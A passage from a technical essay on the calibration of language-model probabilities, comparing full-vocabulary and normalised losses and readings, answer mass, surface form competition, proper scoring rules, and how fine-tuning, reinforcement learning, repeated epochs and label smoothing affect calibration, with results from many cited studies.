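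The advantage of the full-vocabulary loss depends heavily on the wording of the pattern. The appendix also compares ADAPET without label conditioning to PET with its best pattern for each task. ADAPET scores 71.5 on RTE against PET's 71.7, 32.5 on MultiRC against 30.2, and an F1 of 54.9 on CB against 83.5. One possible reason is that a good pattern already makes the label words likely, so the mass term has little to correct, but Tam and colleagues did not measure the answer mass.

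The ablation also changes two things at once, since ADAPET both normalises over the vocabulary and explicitly penalises the wrong labels. A run with the ordinary full log loss and no penalty would have separated the two effects. All these results measure whether the model chose the right label, not how well calibrated it was.

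## Reading the probabilities at inference: the whole vocabulary or the listed answers

A developer who has chosen a training loss makes a similar choice at inference. The confidence in a listed answer can be its raw probability $P(Y \mid X)$, which the model computes over its whole vocabulary, or its normalised probability $P_N(Y \mid X)$, the raw probability divided by the answer mass $M$. Either probability can be used with either loss, so there are four combinations.

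Suppose again that A is right with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Suppose also that training has reached the lowest possible expected loss, and that the model trained on the normalised loss happens to have an answer mass of 0.5.

| Training loss | Reading | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Raw | 0.70 |
| Full | Normalised | 0.70 |
| Normalised | Normalised | 0.70 |
| Normalised | Raw | 0.35 |

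Only the last combination gives a wrong forecast, because the normalised loss does not train $M$ towards any particular value.

If the list sometimes omits the right answer, the two readings of a model trained on the full loss also differ. In the earlier example, where the right answer is unlisted in 20 cases out of 100, the raw probability of A is 0.56 and the normalised probability is 0.70. Both are accurate, since 0.56 is the chance that A is right and 0.70 is the chance that A is right if the right answer is on the list.

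*Typed Decision Models*, a review by Tang and Zheng (2026), describes an experiment that compares the two losses under the same normalised reading. Typed decision models take a list of options with each request and return a probability for each option without writing any text. In the experiment, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to write its answer, then read the probabilities of the label tokens. This model had an AUROC of 0.950. A matched model, trained on a softmax over the allowed labels with an added Brier term, had 0.972. Both had an ECE of 0.050 after temperature scaling, so the choice of training loss made no visible difference to calibration after scaling.

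### What the full distribution keeps

The probability outside the list can belong to a correct answer that nobody listed, a refusal, or an answer in the wrong format. Normalising over the listed answers discards this information, which matters most when the model is likely to refuse. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the first-token probabilities of the option letters with the answers that instruction-tuned models wrote, and found that they often disagreed. The paper warns against relying on first-token probabilities, especially for sensitive questions, where refusals are likely. If a model would begin "I'm sorry" 95% of the time, the normalised probabilities of A to D describe only the other 5%.

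Developers can also use the probability of a refusal directly. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) trained models to begin each response with a special token that marks it as a refusal or a normal answer. At inference, the user sets a threshold, and the model refuses whenever the refusal token's probability exceeds it. This only works if that probability comes from the same softmax as the probabilities of the other tokens.

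The full distribution also lets the model write freely, so developers can estimate probabilities from sampled responses, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, without listing the possible answers in advance.

### What normalising gains

When the answer must come from the list, the normalised probabilities are the right choice. They add up to 1, so a program can compute expected losses from them or score them with the log or Brier score. Normalising also removes differences in answer mass that come only from the prompt's format.

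Those differences can be very large. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) asked up to 20 models multiple-choice questions in four prompt formats and measured the average probability on the four answer letters. Here are the results for two of the formats.

| Type of model | Instructions, then "Correct Answer:" | No instructions, then "The correct answer is" |
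|---|---|---|
| Base (pretrained only) | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Reasoning | 0.70 | 0.09 |

The questions are the same in both columns, so the change in probability mass reflects how well each model follows the format. Müller and colleagues had expected raw probabilities to carry information about a model's general uncertainty, but they concluded that the format had a bigger effect. They also concluded that raw probabilities gave a misleading picture of calibration and that normalising them improved calibration. The improvement was large for the base version of Mistral Small 3.1.

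Normalising cannot correct errors in how a model divides probability among the listed answers. Müller and colleagues found that many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not it was right. The letters can also bias the split. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) asked models whether an answer was true or false, labelled the two options A and B, and normalised over those two tokens. Swapping the labels still substantially changed the probability of "true", so the researchers assigned the labels at random.

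Commercial models pose another practical problem because their interfaces often return only the 20 most probable tokens. If A appears among them with a probability of 0.03 and the other letters are missing, treating the missing letters as zero gives A a normalised probability of 1. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) instead gives each missing option an equal share of the leftover probability, up to a cap, before normalising. The share is a guess, but it keeps A's normalised probability below 1.

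### When a low answer mass is a warning

Suppose a model has to say whether a conference will take place in (A) Paris or (B) Lyon. It gives the letter A a probability of 0.018 and the letter B 0.002. These add up to an answer mass of 0.02, so the normalised probability of A is 0.018/0.02 = 0.90. Whether we can trust that figure depends on which tokens received the remaining 0.98.

| What the model would write with probability 0.98 | Its probability for Paris |
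|---|---|
| "Neither, it has moved to Nice" | 0.018 |
| "The answer is", then A or B in the ratio 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| "Paris" instead of the letter | 0.998 |

The probability the model gives to an answer's meaning lies between $P(Y \mid X)$ and $P(Y \mid X) + 1 - M$, because none, some or all of the unlisted text could express that answer. In this example, the range is 0.018 to 0.998. If the model had given A 0.81 and B 0.09, the normalised probability of A would still be 0.90, but the range would be only 0.81 to 0.91.

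When the answer mass is low, it therefore makes sense to check what else the model would write, by looking at its most probable tokens or sampling a few full responses. It also makes sense to compare each question with others in the same format, because the format strongly affects the mass. A mass of 0.02 is alarming for a model that usually puts 0.99 on the letters, but less so for one that usually puts 0.09 there.

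### Surface form competition

Even when the model favours a listed answer, it may be more likely to write it in other words. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. One of their questions asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The best option is "Whirlpool bath", but a language model is more likely to write "Bathtub", which is not on the list. As in the earlier Paris example, splitting probability between wordings can let a worse option rank first. GPT-3 correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but it ranked "Canada" higher when the researchers changed "USA" to "U.S. of A."

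Normalising over the list does not solve this problem. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) gives an example with a three-word vocabulary, where the question is "Who barks?" and the options are "dog" and "cat".

| Word | Raw probability | Normalised over the options | Summed by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| puppy | 0.3 | – | – |
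| cat | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.4 |

Normalising divides both probabilities by 0.7, so "cat" stays ahead. Adding the probability of "puppy" to that of "dog" would give the right answer, but this requires knowing all the synonyms.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing each option's probability by its probability without the question:

$$\text{score}(Y) = \frac{P(Y \mid X)}{P(Y \mid X_{\text{domain}})}$$

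Here $X_{\text{domain}}$ is a short generic prompt, such as "the answer is:". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.00001 after the generic prompt, while "puddle" has 0.01 and 0.001. The scores are 200 and 10, so the method picks the rarer phrase, "whirlpool bath". With the largest GPT-3, this scoring method raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenbookQA, a set of school science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC-Easy.

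The scores are not probabilities and can be far above 1. Dividing them by their sum would not make them good forecasts, because the correction removes real base rates as well as the effect of wording. If home teams win more often than away teams, a model with no information about the match should give "home" a higher probability, and the correction cancels that difference.

### More answer mass does not always mean more accuracy

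Nobody can measure surface form competition exactly without a full list of synonyms, but Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a simple limit on it. All the probability lost to synonyms must lie outside the list, so it cannot exceed $1 - M$. If $\hat{Y}$ is the most probable option and $Y_2$ the second, synonyms cannot change the model's choice when

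$$1 - M < P(\hat{Y} \mid X) - P(Y_2 \mid X)$$

For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remaining 0.10 is less than the 0.20 gap between them. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45.

Wiegreffe and colleagues then tested six models on MMLU, OpenbookQA and CommonsenseQA, varying the prompt format and including up to eight worked examples. With the options listed by letter and a single example in the prompt, the answer mass was close to 100% for every model. The effect on accuracy depended on the model. This table shows the rank correlation between answer mass and accuracy on two of the datasets, across prompt formats and numbers of examples.

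| Model | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie | −0.84 | −0.88 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 0.45 | −0.62 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

Curie and davinci were trained only to predict the next token, and curie was most accurate when its answer mass was lowest. FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 were also trained on instructions and needed to see the options to do well. These models are all old, but the results suggest that answer mass mostly reflects whether a model has seen which strings are acceptable, not whether it can pick the right one. When Wiegreffe and colleagues showed models the MMLU options without the question, the average mass rose from 0% to 67%. Adding the question raised the mass by only about 3 percentage points but accuracy by about 12.

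They also tested the correction from Holtzman and colleagues. It always improved accuracy when the prompt left out the options, but when the prompt included them, it generally reduced accuracy for the two strongest models. They recommend showing the options and skipping the correction for instruction-tuned models.

Fine-tuning can largely remove the problem. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that UnifiedQA, a fine-tuned T5 model, writes one of the listed answers on 99.4% of OpenbookQA questions. This result is also relevant to the control that Jiang and colleagues left out. If UnifiedQA also put nearly all its probability on the listed answers to their questions, their softmax loss was almost identical to the full log loss, and the drop in ECE came mostly from the extra training.

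### Raw and normalised confidence compared

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compared the two readings on five open models and seven tasks. Four tasks have fixed labels: BoolQ, CommonsenseQA, AG News (sorting news articles by topic) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible ending). The other three are GSM8K, TriviaQA with retrieved documents, and TriviaQA without them. In these, the model writes an answer and then says "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it is correct. The researchers took the probability of the label or of "Yes", with and without normalising, and measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

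| Model | Average AUROC, raw | Average AUROC, normalised | Largest gain on one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.538 | 0.748 | 0.331 (BoolQ) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.654 | 0.771 | 0.286 (BoolQ) |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.791 | 0.792 | 0.010 (AG News) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.755 | 0.806 | 0.116 (GSM8K) |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.799 | 0.810 | 0.050 (CommonsenseQA) |

The paper reports gains of up to 33.1%, meaning percentage points. The largest was for Gemma-3-4B on BoolQ, where normalising raised the AUROC from 0.457 to 0.788. A value below 0.5 means that the raw probability tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Normalising lowered the AUROC slightly in 5 of the 35 cases and left it unchanged in one, although the paper says that it helps consistently. The largest drop was 0.018, for Qwen3-30B on BoolQ.

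Normalising cannot change which option ranks first on a question, but it changes the AUROC because $M$ differs between questions. When a model is nearly certain of all its answers, tiny differences in $M$ are enough to change the AUROC. Here is an example with two questions.

| Model's answer | Normalised | Answer mass | Raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9999 | 0.9980 | 0.9979 |
| Wrong | 0.9990 | 0.9995 | 0.9985 |

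Normalising the probabilities moves the right answer from the lower rank to the higher one, although almost no probability lies outside the list in either case, so a very small correction can produce a large gain in AUROC. This may have happened with Gemma-3-4B, which was right on 83.9% of BoolQ questions with an ECE of 0.154, so its average normalised confidence was probably about 0.99. Xie and colleagues also say that normalising left the ECE similar, which would be surprising if much of the probability had been outside the list.

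### Fine-tuning moves the probability onto the labels

Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways, each for 1,600 steps. All three used the same 35,000 examples (5,000 for each of the seven tasks). Supervised fine-tuning used the ordinary full log loss. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rewarded right answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0. DPO trained the model to prefer a right response to a wrong one. Neither GRPO nor DPO scores the model's probabilities as forecasts.

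For GSM8K and TriviaQA, the model was fine-tuned on its own correct responses instead of the reference solutions. Training on the original GSM8K solutions lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, whereas training on its own solutions raised it to 94.6%. The model was also trained to judge its answers by saying "Yes" or "No" to a mix of correct and incorrect responses.

The table gives averages over the seven tasks, all with normalised confidence.

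| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning was clearly the best on all three measures. The abstract says that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but both had a lower ECE than the original model, and only DPO had a lower AUROC. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, since a model that is always nearly certain becomes better calibrated when it is right more often. The original Qwen3 had already been trained with GRPO, so it was not a neutral baseline.

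The change is easiest to see when the answers are sorted by confidence into ten groups of equal size. These are the four least confident groups on CommonsenseQA.

| Group | Original: confidence | Original: accuracy | Fine-tuned: confidence | Fine-tuned: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.792 | 0.410 | 0.455 | 0.459 |
| 2 | 0.994 | 0.516 | 0.614 | 0.607 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.713 | 0.739 | 0.680 |
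| 4 | 1.000 | 0.664 | 0.831 | 0.836 |

The original model's confidence was 1.000 in all the remaining groups. This makes it hard to choose a useful threshold. On TriviaQA, Xie and colleagues retrieved documents only when confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered retrieval from 25% to 31% for the original model and from 2% to 84% for the fine-tuned model. At a threshold of 0.7, the fine-tuned model retrieved documents for 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain it would get from always retrieving them.

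These results cover only the tasks in the training data. Xie and colleagues don't report log or Brier scores, but the much lower ECE and higher AUROC suggest that the probabilities became better calibrated and more informative.

The two readings should converge after this kind of training. The gap between them is

$$P_N(Y \mid X) - P(Y \mid X) = (1 - M)\,P_N(Y \mid X) \le 1 - M$$

so an answer mass of 0.99 keeps them within 0.01 of each other. The full log loss pushes $M$ towards 1 when every training answer is on the list. The order of the answers should also become more stable, because the fine-tuned model's confidences are spread out and small differences in mass seldom reverse them. But Xie and colleagues give no raw confidences for the fine-tuned model, so their results do not show the convergence directly. A developer can check it by recording $M$ during evaluation. The argument doesn't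 apply to a model trained on the normalised loss, where normalising remains necessary.

### Scoring a model in a way it was not trained for

The probability of an answer's letter also differs from the probability of its full text, and fine-tuning on one may not improve the other. Sood and Savelka measured this with three training methods. One trains a separate scoring layer on all the options, another trains the model on the letter of the right answer, and the third trains it on the text of the right answer alone. This table shows each Qwen3 model's accuracy on HellaSwag when scored the way it was trained.

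| Model size | Scoring layer | Letter | Right answer's text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 81.0% | 78.5% | 53.0% |
| 1.7B | 90.8% | 89.3% | 66.8% |
| 4B | 94.2% | 93.9% | 75.5% |
| 8B | 95.6% | 95.5% | 80.2% |

Models trained only on the text of the right answer did worst on all five benchmarks, often by ten points or more. Sood and Savelka attribute this to training without wrong options. These models also never see the other options in the prompt, unlike the models that choose a letter.

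At 0.6B, the scoring layer scored 2.2 to 3.1 points higher than the letter on four benchmarks and 0.4 lower on ARC-Challenge, which has only 1,119 training questions. In the summary, the advantage is also 2–3% at 1.7B, but in the detailed results it ranges from −0.1 to 2.5 points. At 4B and 8B, the letter did better in five of the ten comparisons, and none of the differences was significant.

Changing the scoring method had a much larger effect. When Sood and Savelka ignored the 1.7B model's new scoring layer and ranked the HellaSwag endings by the probability of their text, accuracy fell from 90.8% to 59.2%, even after adjusting for the length of each ending. Without that adjustment it was about 43%, roughly the same as before fine-tuning (44.6%). Fine-tuning greatly improved the scores from the new layer but barely changed how the model ranked the endings as text.

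The models trained on letters had a similar problem. On HellaSwag, the 4B model's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 68.3% when Sood and Savelka ranked the endings as text, without listing the options in the prompt. Most of this drop came from the changed prompt, since text probabilities still gave 91–93% with the original prompt format. But on PIQA, the 1.7B model's accuracy fell from 82.6% to about 58% even with the original format.

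These figures measure accuracy, but the same caution applies to calibration. Fine-tuning may calibrate the probabilities of the letters in one prompt format without calibrating the probability of the answer's text, or of the same letters in another format. Developers should therefore test calibration with the same prompt format and the same method of reading the probabilities that they intend to use.

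With a scoring layer in place of token probabilities, the model also can no longer write text or refuse, and there is no answer mass to indicate that the list might be wrong. Its probabilities add up to 1 over any list, even one that contains only wrong answers. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) draws the same contrast between language models and typed decision models such as Laya, whose probabilities cover only the options.

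Two recent designs restore some of the missing information by adding an explicit option. *Jeva* (2026) includes an outcome for "no option applies", so that a missing answer looks different from uncertainty among the listed ones. It detected missing answers almost perfectly on a set of banking questions with 16 options. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) trains a "none of these" option, but each data source uses one fixed description of it, so the model may not recognise other wordings. Like the censored score, the log loss over such a list trains the model to forecast how often the right answer is missing. Unlike answer mass, this forecast requires training examples in which none of the options is right.

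## When minimising a proper score gives calibrated probabilities, and when it does not

Fine-tuning on the log loss gave Xie and colleagues much better calibrated probabilities, and they offer the usual explanation. Minimising cross-entropy brings the model's distribution close to that of the training data, so its probabilities should match the frequencies in the data. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

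1. The log score is strictly proper, so its expected value is best only at the true probabilities.
2. Training minimises the expected log loss on the questions the model will face.
3. The model can represent the true probabilities.

If all of these hold, the trained model outputs the true probabilities, which are calibrated. Strict propriety is a theorem, but the other two premises are claims about models and data, and either can fail. No language model represents the truth about every question, yet many are well calibrated, so calibration must require less than this argument assumes.

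### A model that cannot represent the truth

Logistic regression computes a logit as a straight-line function of its input $x$ and turns it into a probability. The user guide for the machine-learning library scikit-learn describes logistic regression as well calibrated by default because it optimises the log loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. Half of all cases are "no", with $x$ spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are "yes", with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of "yes" is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. The logistic regression with the lowest expected log loss has a logit of about $1.45x$.

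| x | True probability of "yes" | Logistic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.90 |

Logistic regression could also forecast 0.5 every time and be perfectly calibrated. But this forecast has an expected log loss of 0.693, compared with 0.424 for the miscalibrated one, so training moves away from it.

A simple correction is to change every forecast between 0.19 and 0.81 to 0.5 and the others to 0 or 1, which lowers the loss to 0.347, the lowest possible value. Logistic regression cannot make this correction itself, because its logit has to be a straight line.

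### Local loss optimality

Błasiok and colleagues replace the assumption that the model can represent the truth with a weaker condition they call local optimality, which means that no simple adjustment of the model's outputs would reduce its expected loss by much.

If the event happens in 60% of the questions to which a model gives a probability of 70%, changing 70% to 60% on these questions lowers the expected log loss from 0.696 to 0.673. If the event happens in 70% of them, any other number would raise the loss, because the log score is strictly proper. A forecaster is therefore perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its forecasts (replacing a probability with another wherever it appears) lowers its expected loss. This holds for every strictly proper score, however far the forecasts are from the truth.

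A network cannot easily compute every relabelling, such as one that changes 0.700 and leaves 0.701 alone. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only gradual adjustments, which add an amount $\eta(f)$ to each forecast $f$, where $\eta$ has a slope between −1 and 1. They call the largest possible saving in expected loss the post-processing gap. To measure miscalibration, they use the smooth calibration error, which avoids the bins of ECE:

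$$\text{smCE} = \max_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - f)\,\eta(f)\bigr]$$

Here $y$ is 1 or 0, and $\eta$ also has to stay between −1 and 1. For the squared error, they prove that

$$\text{smCE}^2 \;\le\; \text{gap} \;\le\; 2\,\text{smCE}$$

Expanding the square shows that changing $f$ to $f + \eta$ lowers the expected squared error by $2\,\mathbb{E}[(y-f)\eta] - \mathbb{E}[\eta^2]$, which is at most 2 smCE. The lower bound comes from taking the $\eta$ that attains the smooth calibration error $\beta$ and multiplying it by $\beta$, which gives a reduction of at least $2\beta^2 - \beta^2 = \beta^2$. A model that always forecasts 0.7 for events that happen 60% of the time has an smCE of 0.1, and correcting it lowers the squared error from 0.25 to 0.24, a reduction equal to the lower bound, 0.1².

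For the log loss, the adjustments apply to the logit instead of the probability and can shift it by at most 4. The lower bound becomes $2\,\text{smCE}^2 \le \text{gap}$. So if no such adjustment reduces the loss by more than 0.005 nats, the smooth calibration error (smCE) is at most 0.05.

Developers can therefore test calibration by fitting a temperature or a correction curve on half of the held-out questions and checking whether it lowers the log loss on the other half. A clear drop shows that the model is miscalibrated. If there is no drop, that is weaker evidence that the model is calibrated, since another adjustment might still have lowered the loss.

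Deep networks have a better chance of passing than logistic regression, because a few extra layers can compute a gradual adjustment. Błasiok and colleagues prove a version of this for training that minimises the squared error plus $\lambda$ times a measure of the model's complexity. If every gradual adjustment adds at most 1 to the complexity, none can lower the squared error by more than $\lambda$, because otherwise training would have chosen the adjusted model. They only conjecture that ordinary gradient descent behaves similarly. Their theorems also concern yes-or-no events and the expected loss on new cases, whereas a language model chooses among a vast number of strings.

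### Calibration over meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues extend the idea to text. They take the most probable meaning among a model's responses as the model's answer and test whether its probability matches how often such answers are right.

Suppose a model gives the answer "Paris" a total probability of 0.7 across all its wordings, but is right on only 60% of such questions. We can correct this by multiplying the probability of every Paris response by $r = 0.643$ and rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. The total for Paris becomes 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no reweighting of this kind, with a factor that depends only on the model's confidence, lowers its expected log loss.

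A language model has to make such a correction one token at a time. Let $g$ be the probability that the finished answer will mean Paris, given the text so far and a candidate next token. The model has to multiply that token's probability by $1 + (r - 1)g$ and then rescale.

| First token | Original probability | g | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 | 1 | 0.343 |
| It's | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.524 |
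| Lyon | 0.10 | 0 | 0.133 |

After "It's", the same rule lowers the chance of a Paris ending from 0.60 to 0.49, which brings the total for Paris to 0.343 + 0.524 × 0.49 = 0.60. The correction is simple if the model can already predict $g$, but difficult if it cannot predict what it will end up answering. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect base models, which have only been pretrained, to be calibrated when they can predict the meaning of their own answer before writing it, whether or not that answer is correct.

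The links in their argument have different kinds of support.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Calibration over meanings is equivalent to having nothing to gain from these reweightings | Theorem |
| A model that can predict the meaning of its answer needs only a small extra circuit to apply them | Theorem, but about what a network can represent, not what it will learn |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused | Assumption, with a proof for a related, simpler setting |

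They then ran more than 650 evaluations on base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two sets of factual questions. They sampled 50 responses to each question.

Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration varied little with wording or with model size, even below a billion parameters. When base models wrote out their reasoning first, they became underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but many samples ended in other answers, so its share of the samples was lower than its accuracy.

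This fits the theory, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. To test this more directly, the researchers trained small adapters on Qwen2.5 models to produce the distribution of final answers immediately. The original model tended to be well calibrated in settings where the adapter predicted this distribution well. The test covers 15 combinations of model size and response style on one dataset, so it supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't prove it.

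The theory has two limits that matter for forecasting. It covers only confidence in the top answer, because correcting the whole distribution would take too many adjustments to learn. It also requires questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because people often write the wrong answers to them.

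### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Most of the instruction-tuned models in the same experiments were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Reinforcement learning no longer trains the model to minimise a proper score.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the change on MMLU with six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They also tested the effect of the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. The averages over the six are:

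| Model and prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Instruction-tuned, same prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

The Brier score got worse although accuracy improved. The template also affected how models judged whether a given answer was true. Their average probability of "true" was 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared in the model's own turn than when it appeared in the user's. Developers can therefore reduce overconfidence by presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model to judge it.

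Companies usually produce instruction-tuned models with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so this comparison does not show which stage worsens calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues separated the stages for one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The version with only supervised fine-tuning stayed fairly well calibrated, while a further round of DPO made calibration much worse. Xie and colleagues' results with Qwen3 suggest that log-score training can also restore calibration in a model that has been through reinforcement learning.

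### One label, many epochs

Even with the log loss, training minimises the loss on the training examples, not the expected loss on new questions. The two can differ greatly when a model trains for several epochs and memorises the one label it has for each question.

If each question in a set has a 70% chance of "yes", a good model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on all of them before it memorises anything. If it can tell the questions apart, it can lower its training loss further only by moving each probability towards that question's training label. The last column gives the expected loss on a hypothetical fresh outcome for each question.

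| Forecast | Training loss | Loss on fresh outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for "yes" on every question | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 for the observed label | 0.105 | 1.028 |
| 0.99 for the observed label | 0.010 | 1.940 |

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, isolated the effect of repetition by training a model on its own answers. If the answers $y$ are exact samples from the model's distribution $p$, the expected gradient is zero:

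$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[\nabla \log p(y)] = \sum_y \nabla p(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The model already matches the distribution of its training data, so any systematic rise in confidence must come from the training procedure. The standard procedure had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on those answers for two epochs, and repeated this for five rounds. It also used top-p sampling, which removes the least likely tokens. The table shows how much of the entropy of the model's answers each round preserved, on average.

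| Procedure | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Standard, two epochs | 79.5% |
| Two epochs, exact sampling | 85.6% |
| Two epochs on half the answers | 88.1% |
| One epoch on all the answers | 94.4% |

The runs in the last two rows used the same number of training steps, so repetition itself makes the model sharper. With one epoch and exact sampling, the entropy stayed flat, although the researchers ran this version only once.

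The standard procedure barely changed accuracy on separate multiple-choice questions (57.3% before and 56.7% after) but raised confidence. The model's probabilities had been calibrated with a temperature beforehand, yet its average confidence ended 4.9 percentage points above its accuracy. Accuracy on the most confident fifth of the questions fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. The one-epoch version with exact sampling was underconfident on these questions by 7.3 points, so keeping the entropy of generated text constant does not guarantee calibration elsewhere.

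Developers who watch only accuracy may not notice the problem. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 repeatedly on long worked solutions. The model's training loss approached zero and its loss on held-out solutions rose substantially, while its accuracy kept improving. Part of the improvement came from learning to finish an answer, which the model did 24% of the time after one epoch and about 89% after 32. Training this way may be sensible for solving problems, but it is a poor choice for forecasting.

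Nakkiran and colleagues use the same distinction to explain why base language models are usually better calibrated than many older image classifiers. Language model developers stop training before the held-out loss rises, while classifier developers often kept training as long as accuracy improved.

### Facts the model already has

Besides repeated training, fine-tuning on questions a model can already answer can make it overconfident. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, sorted training questions by whether the model could already answer them. When they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA questions it could already answer, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps but confidence kept rising. Its average confidence exceeded 85% on both wrong and right answers. When they fine-tuned it on questions it could not yet answer, accuracy and confidence rose together.

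The log loss can explain the rise, because it keeps raising the model's confidence in answers that are already right, as the softmax loss does in answer selection. Removing a quarter of the familiar questions did not solve the problem, because it improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests 12 confidence scores on six models and three tasks (translation, question answering and mathematics). It measures how well each score ranks good outputs above bad ones, so it cannot show whether a stated confidence of 70% means a 70% chance of being right. After fine-tuning, the ranking was worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of score, model and task and better in 104. Of these changes, 43 declines and 47 improvements were statistically significant. The ranking measure, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is random, could drop by as much as 0.29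 from one epoch to the next. The number of training examples made a significant difference in 31 combinations, or 13 when the number of training steps was held at 2,500. Average log probabilities tended to rise with each epoch whether or not the outputs improved, which is consistent with the overconfidence in the other experiments.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing gives the model a reason to stop before it reaches certainty. It mixes the observed label with a uniform distribution over all $K$ possible outputs. With a smoothing rate $\beta$, the target for output $k$ is $(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{1}[k=y] + \beta/K$. If the true probabilities are $q$, the expected loss is lowest at

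$$p_k = (1 - \beta)\,q_k + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

This differs from $q$ unless $q$ is uniform, so the smoothed loss is not proper. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) points out that smoothing gives the same expected targets as switching some labels at random. With two outcomes and $\beta = 0.1$, smoothing is equivalent to switching 5% of the labels.

| True probability | Best forecast with smoothing | Extra expected log loss |
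|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.941 | 0.033 |

The bias is negligible for uncertain events but serious for rare ones, since a risk of 0.1% becomes a forecast of 5.1%. Smoothing also limits the harm from memorisation. In the earlier example with a 70% chance of "yes", a model that memorises its smoothed targets gives each observed label a probability of 0.95 and has a loss of 1.288 on fresh outcomes. This is lower than the loss of 1.940 at a probability of 0.99, but about twice the 0.611 from forecasting 70%. Stopping training before the model memorises the labels would be better than smoothing them.

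In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned three models on three sets of instructions, with and without smoothing at $\beta = 0.1$. This table shows the ECE on MMLU, first without smoothing and then with it.

| Model | Alpaca | Tulu3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
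| Gemma2-2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

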